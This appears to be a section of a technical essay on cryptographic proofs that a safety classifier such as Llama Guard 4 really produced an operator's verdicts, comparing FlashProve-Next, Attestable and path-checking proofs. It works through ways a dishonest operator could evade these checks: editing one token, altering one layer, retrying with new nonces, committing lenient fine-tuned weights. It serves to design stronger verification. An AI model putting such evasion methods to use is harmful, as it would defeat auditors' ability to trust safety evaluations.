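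FlashProve, an open-source library that Rinberg and colleagues released in 2026, can prove runs of a model with 400 billion parameters. Song reports that its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time the model takes to read its input. Reading the input is nearly all the work for a classifier like Llama Guard 4. If one GPU needed ten minutes to classify the 10,000 responses, proving the verdicts at this ratio would take 12 to 16 hours, which would be practical for many evaluators. But FlashProve proves runs of a model that uses integer arithmetic, and its developers measured the ratio on a model much larger than Llama Guard 4.

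The start-up Attestable announced a $20 million investment in August 2026 and claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the IT company noze, Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 GPU with a single input of 16,000 tokens, and 77 tokens per second with four inputs of 4,000 tokens each. If these figures count input tokens, 10,000 classifier inputs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 36 hours at the higher speed.

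Attestable calls these figures alpha results. Its system accepts at most 16,000 tokens and converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers. noze points out that the company hadn't named its proof system or stated how much memory the prover needs. As of August 12, it had also published nothing that would let an outsider repeat the benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't yet check the speed Attestable claims or assess how hard its proofs would be to forge.

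FlashProve-Next includes code and much more detail, but it is an unreviewed preprint, dated November 2026, by Song, an independent researcher. Song needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove that Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters, produced one response. With preparation, it took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the response. Checking the 8-megabyte proof took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. The preprint's headline figure of 10.1 milliseconds is for a small test circuit, not a model's response.

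At 450 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take one GPU 52 days, and checking them would take another 30 hours. Proofs for Llama Guard 4 could take more or less time, because it has 20 times as many parameters but writes very short outputs. Song suggests proving a random 1% of responses. For the evaluator, that is 100 proofs and about 12.5 hours of GPU time. If the proof failed for every altered verdict in the sample, these 100 proofs would catch the operator about as often as re-running 100 verdicts.

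In one set of tests, Song's verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest attempts, including runs with 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a changed system prompt and an edited reply.

The first version of FlashProve-Next doesn't cover text or decisions from external classifiers unless the provider commits to the classifier as a separate model. A chat company could therefore prove its model's answers without proving that its safety classifier ran. If it says the classifier blocked a request, it only needs a public policy code to justify the empty answer. In the running example, the classifier is the model whose output the operator has to prove, so the operator would commit to Llama Guard 4 itself. The commitment would include any hidden template, so the operator couldn't quietly remove half of the hazard categories. But the first version doesn't prove log-probabilities, so the evaluator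 couldn't get proven scores.

### One changed verdict

To save time, FlashProve-Next checks a random selection of the computation and of the generated tokens. Its guarantee covers a response only if at least half of the generated tokens break the committed rule for choosing tokens, or at least half of the computation in one of two categories is wrong. Song chose these thresholds to catch operators who save money by running a cheaper model, since almost everything in such a run is wrong. An operator who wants a lower flag rate may change only one token, and could therefore stay below both thresholds.

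Suppose the operator runs the right classifier, replaces "unsafe" with "safe", and lets the model finish from there. The token that ends the output also counts as a generated token. If the output is just "safe" and the end token, exactly half of the tokens are wrong, so the guarantee covers it. If the classifier outputs a line break first, only one of three tokens is wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies.

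Song writes that a response below the thresholds would still be accepted. That is too pessimistic, because the verifier rejects the proof whenever the random selection includes a wrong token. The sampling formula for re-runs applies here to tokens, with 51 draws in the mode where an outsider supplies the randomness:

| Output after the edit | Wrong tokens | Covered by the guarantee | Chance of passing one check |
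|---|---|---|---|
| "safe", end | 1 of 2 | yes | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| line break, "safe", end | 1 of 3 | no | about 1 in a billion |
| "unsafe" and a hazard code, 5 tokens with the end, code changed | 1 of 5 | no | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 300 tokens of reasoning and verdict, verdict changed | 1 of 300 | no | 84% |

A short verdict is therefore fairly safe from this edit even below the threshold, but a classifier that reasons first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is not. If the evaluator demanded a proof for every verdict, it would probably catch the operator, since the chance that all 100 altered verdicts pass is about 1 in 25 million. If it checked only a random 1% of the verdicts, it would have about a 15% chance of catching any. A reader might also notice reasoning that contradicts the verdict.

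These odds assume that the operator gets one attempt. In the other mode, a hash of the operator's own commitments determines the selection, so the operator can retry until the selection misses any wrong tokens, as it could with a re-run sample chosen by the capture's hash. That mode uses 105 draws, but a single wrong token in 300 still passes 70% of the time, so an operator would rarely need more than a few attempts. As with re-runs, the evaluator can prevent this by sending its own random seed only after receiving the commitment.

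Lower thresholds are of limited help. In the self-checking mode, Song needs 315 samples for thresholds of one half and 2,073 for thresholds of one tenth, so proving takes about 6.6 times as much work. One token in 300 is still far below one tenth. For a classifier that writes two or three tokens, checking every token would be a better design.

That still wouldn't stop an operator who tampers with the computation before the token. The operator could alter one layer's output so that the model itself arrives at "safe". Every token would then obey the rule, and only the checks on the computation could expose the change. If the altered part makes up 2% of the computation that the 51 relevant draws sample, all of them miss it 36% of the time. The first row of the table therefore overstates how well the proof protects a two-token verdict against an operator who knows the system.

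Random token choice also lets the operator rerun the classifier until it gets the verdict it wants. FlashProve-Next mixes a random value from the operator, the server nonce, into the choice of each token, and Song lists repeated attempts with new nonces as something the system doesn't prevent. If Llama Guard 4 would output "safe" 20% of the time on a borderline response, the operator would need about five attempts on average to get a genuine "safe" with a valid proof. A committed rule that always picks the most likely token would remove most of this freedom.

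### Checking one path through the network

A proof can take much less computation if it only has to detect that the operator ran a different model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to every activation in a run. The verifier then picks a random output node and works backwards, choosing one random node per layer until it reaches the input. At each node, the operator reveals the weights and activations that feed into it, and the verifier checks that they give the claimed value.

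Checking the whole path matters because checking isolated nodes worked badly. Different models often differ measurably only in their later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even if the wrong model ran.

Anchuri and colleagues report that this reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs somewhat larger. They tested it on Llama 2 7B and on two small image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The paths distinguished the two classifiers even on dog pictures, which both could recognise. The researchers also tried several ways to forge matching activations and never succeeded across millions of paths. But the proof reveals weights and activations along the path, so it isn't zero-knowledge, and the developer of a closed classifier might refuse to use it.

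It is also weak against an operator who makes only a small change to the right model. If the operator alters one node in a layer of N nodes, checking one path detects the change with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 5,000 nodes, the verifier would need to check about 15,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection, which would remove most of the speed advantage.

Anchuri and colleagues say their security argument extends to arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible outputs, because the cheater can only flip the answer. This would be very useful for safety classifiers, but the claim seems hard to reconcile with the 1/N limit. An operator might be able to flip "unsafe" to "safe" by giving one node near the output an extreme value, and most paths would miss that node. Until somebody tests this attack on a safety classifier, the method is better evidence that the operator didn't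 swap the model than that it didn't edit the verdicts.

### Tying the commitment to a model name

A valid proof shows that the verdict was computed with the weights the operator committed to, but not that those weights are Llama Guard 4's. The operator could fine-tune a copy to be more lenient, commit to the copy's weights under Meta's name, and give a valid proof for every verdict.

Anchuri and colleagues assume that somebody computes the commitment correctly after training and publishes it in a public repository. Ron and Monperrus (2026) face the same problem with compilers in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*. Their system proves that a specific compiler produced a file, but both sides must first agree on the compiler's hash through a trusted channel outside the proof, such as a signature from a known authority.

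For an open classifier, the evaluator can compute the commitment from Meta's published weights and compare it with the operator's. FlashProve-Next mixes secret random values into its commitments to protect closed models, so the operator would have to reveal those values first. Meta could also publish a commitment.

Outsiders can't do this with a closed classifier, so they need the developer to sign a statement linking the commitment to the model's name and version. Even then, the developer could commit to different weights from those it uses elsewhere. Auditing the committed model, as in Imamura's design, would at least establish its error rate. The model's size is not reassuring, because Song cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) in which a nominally large model contains weights that contribute almost nothing to the computation, even though its outputs do come from the committed weights.

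The evaluator also has to trust the proof software instead of the chip's manufacturer. Ron and Monperrus warn that a bug in it could let someone prove an execution that never happened. Song has used a computer to check many of the mathematical arguments behind FlashProve-Next, but not yet the link between them and the code that builds the proofs. In practice, such bugs may matter more than the tiny theoretical chance of a forgery. If there were a 1% chance that a dishonest operator knew of a usable bug, a valid proof would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 100, however small that theoretical chance was.

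### What the proof leaves open about the machine

These proofs can strongly support the verdict claim if the commitment belongs to the named classifier and the checks are strict enough to catch a single changed verdict. They do not support the part of the execution claim about the machine. Song states that the proof is about possession of a valid computation, "not about which GPU executed what".

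As with a matching re-run, the proof would be just as valid if the operator had sent the responses elsewhere to be classified. If the weights are public, a subcontractor could even produce the proof. The proof is therefore no evidence of where the classifier ran, since its likelihood ratio for the location is 1.

The date is a little easier to establish. FlashProve-Next includes a nonce from the client in each proof, so the operator can't submit a proof made in March as a new one in June. But the nonce only shows that somebody made the proof after receiving the nonce. An operator who had saved the intermediate values in March could probably use them for a new proof, because the same weights and input give the same values. The proof also doesn't rule out late screening. Song notes that computing the values afterwards takes at least as much computation as an honest run, which removes the incentive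 to skip the work but doesn't stop an operator from delaying it.

An evaluator who also needs to know which machine was used could have the proof software run in an attested environment and include a hash of the proof in the hardware report. The evidence identifying the machine would be only as reliable as the hardware attestation, but the proof of the verdicts would still hold if someone later broke the chip's security.
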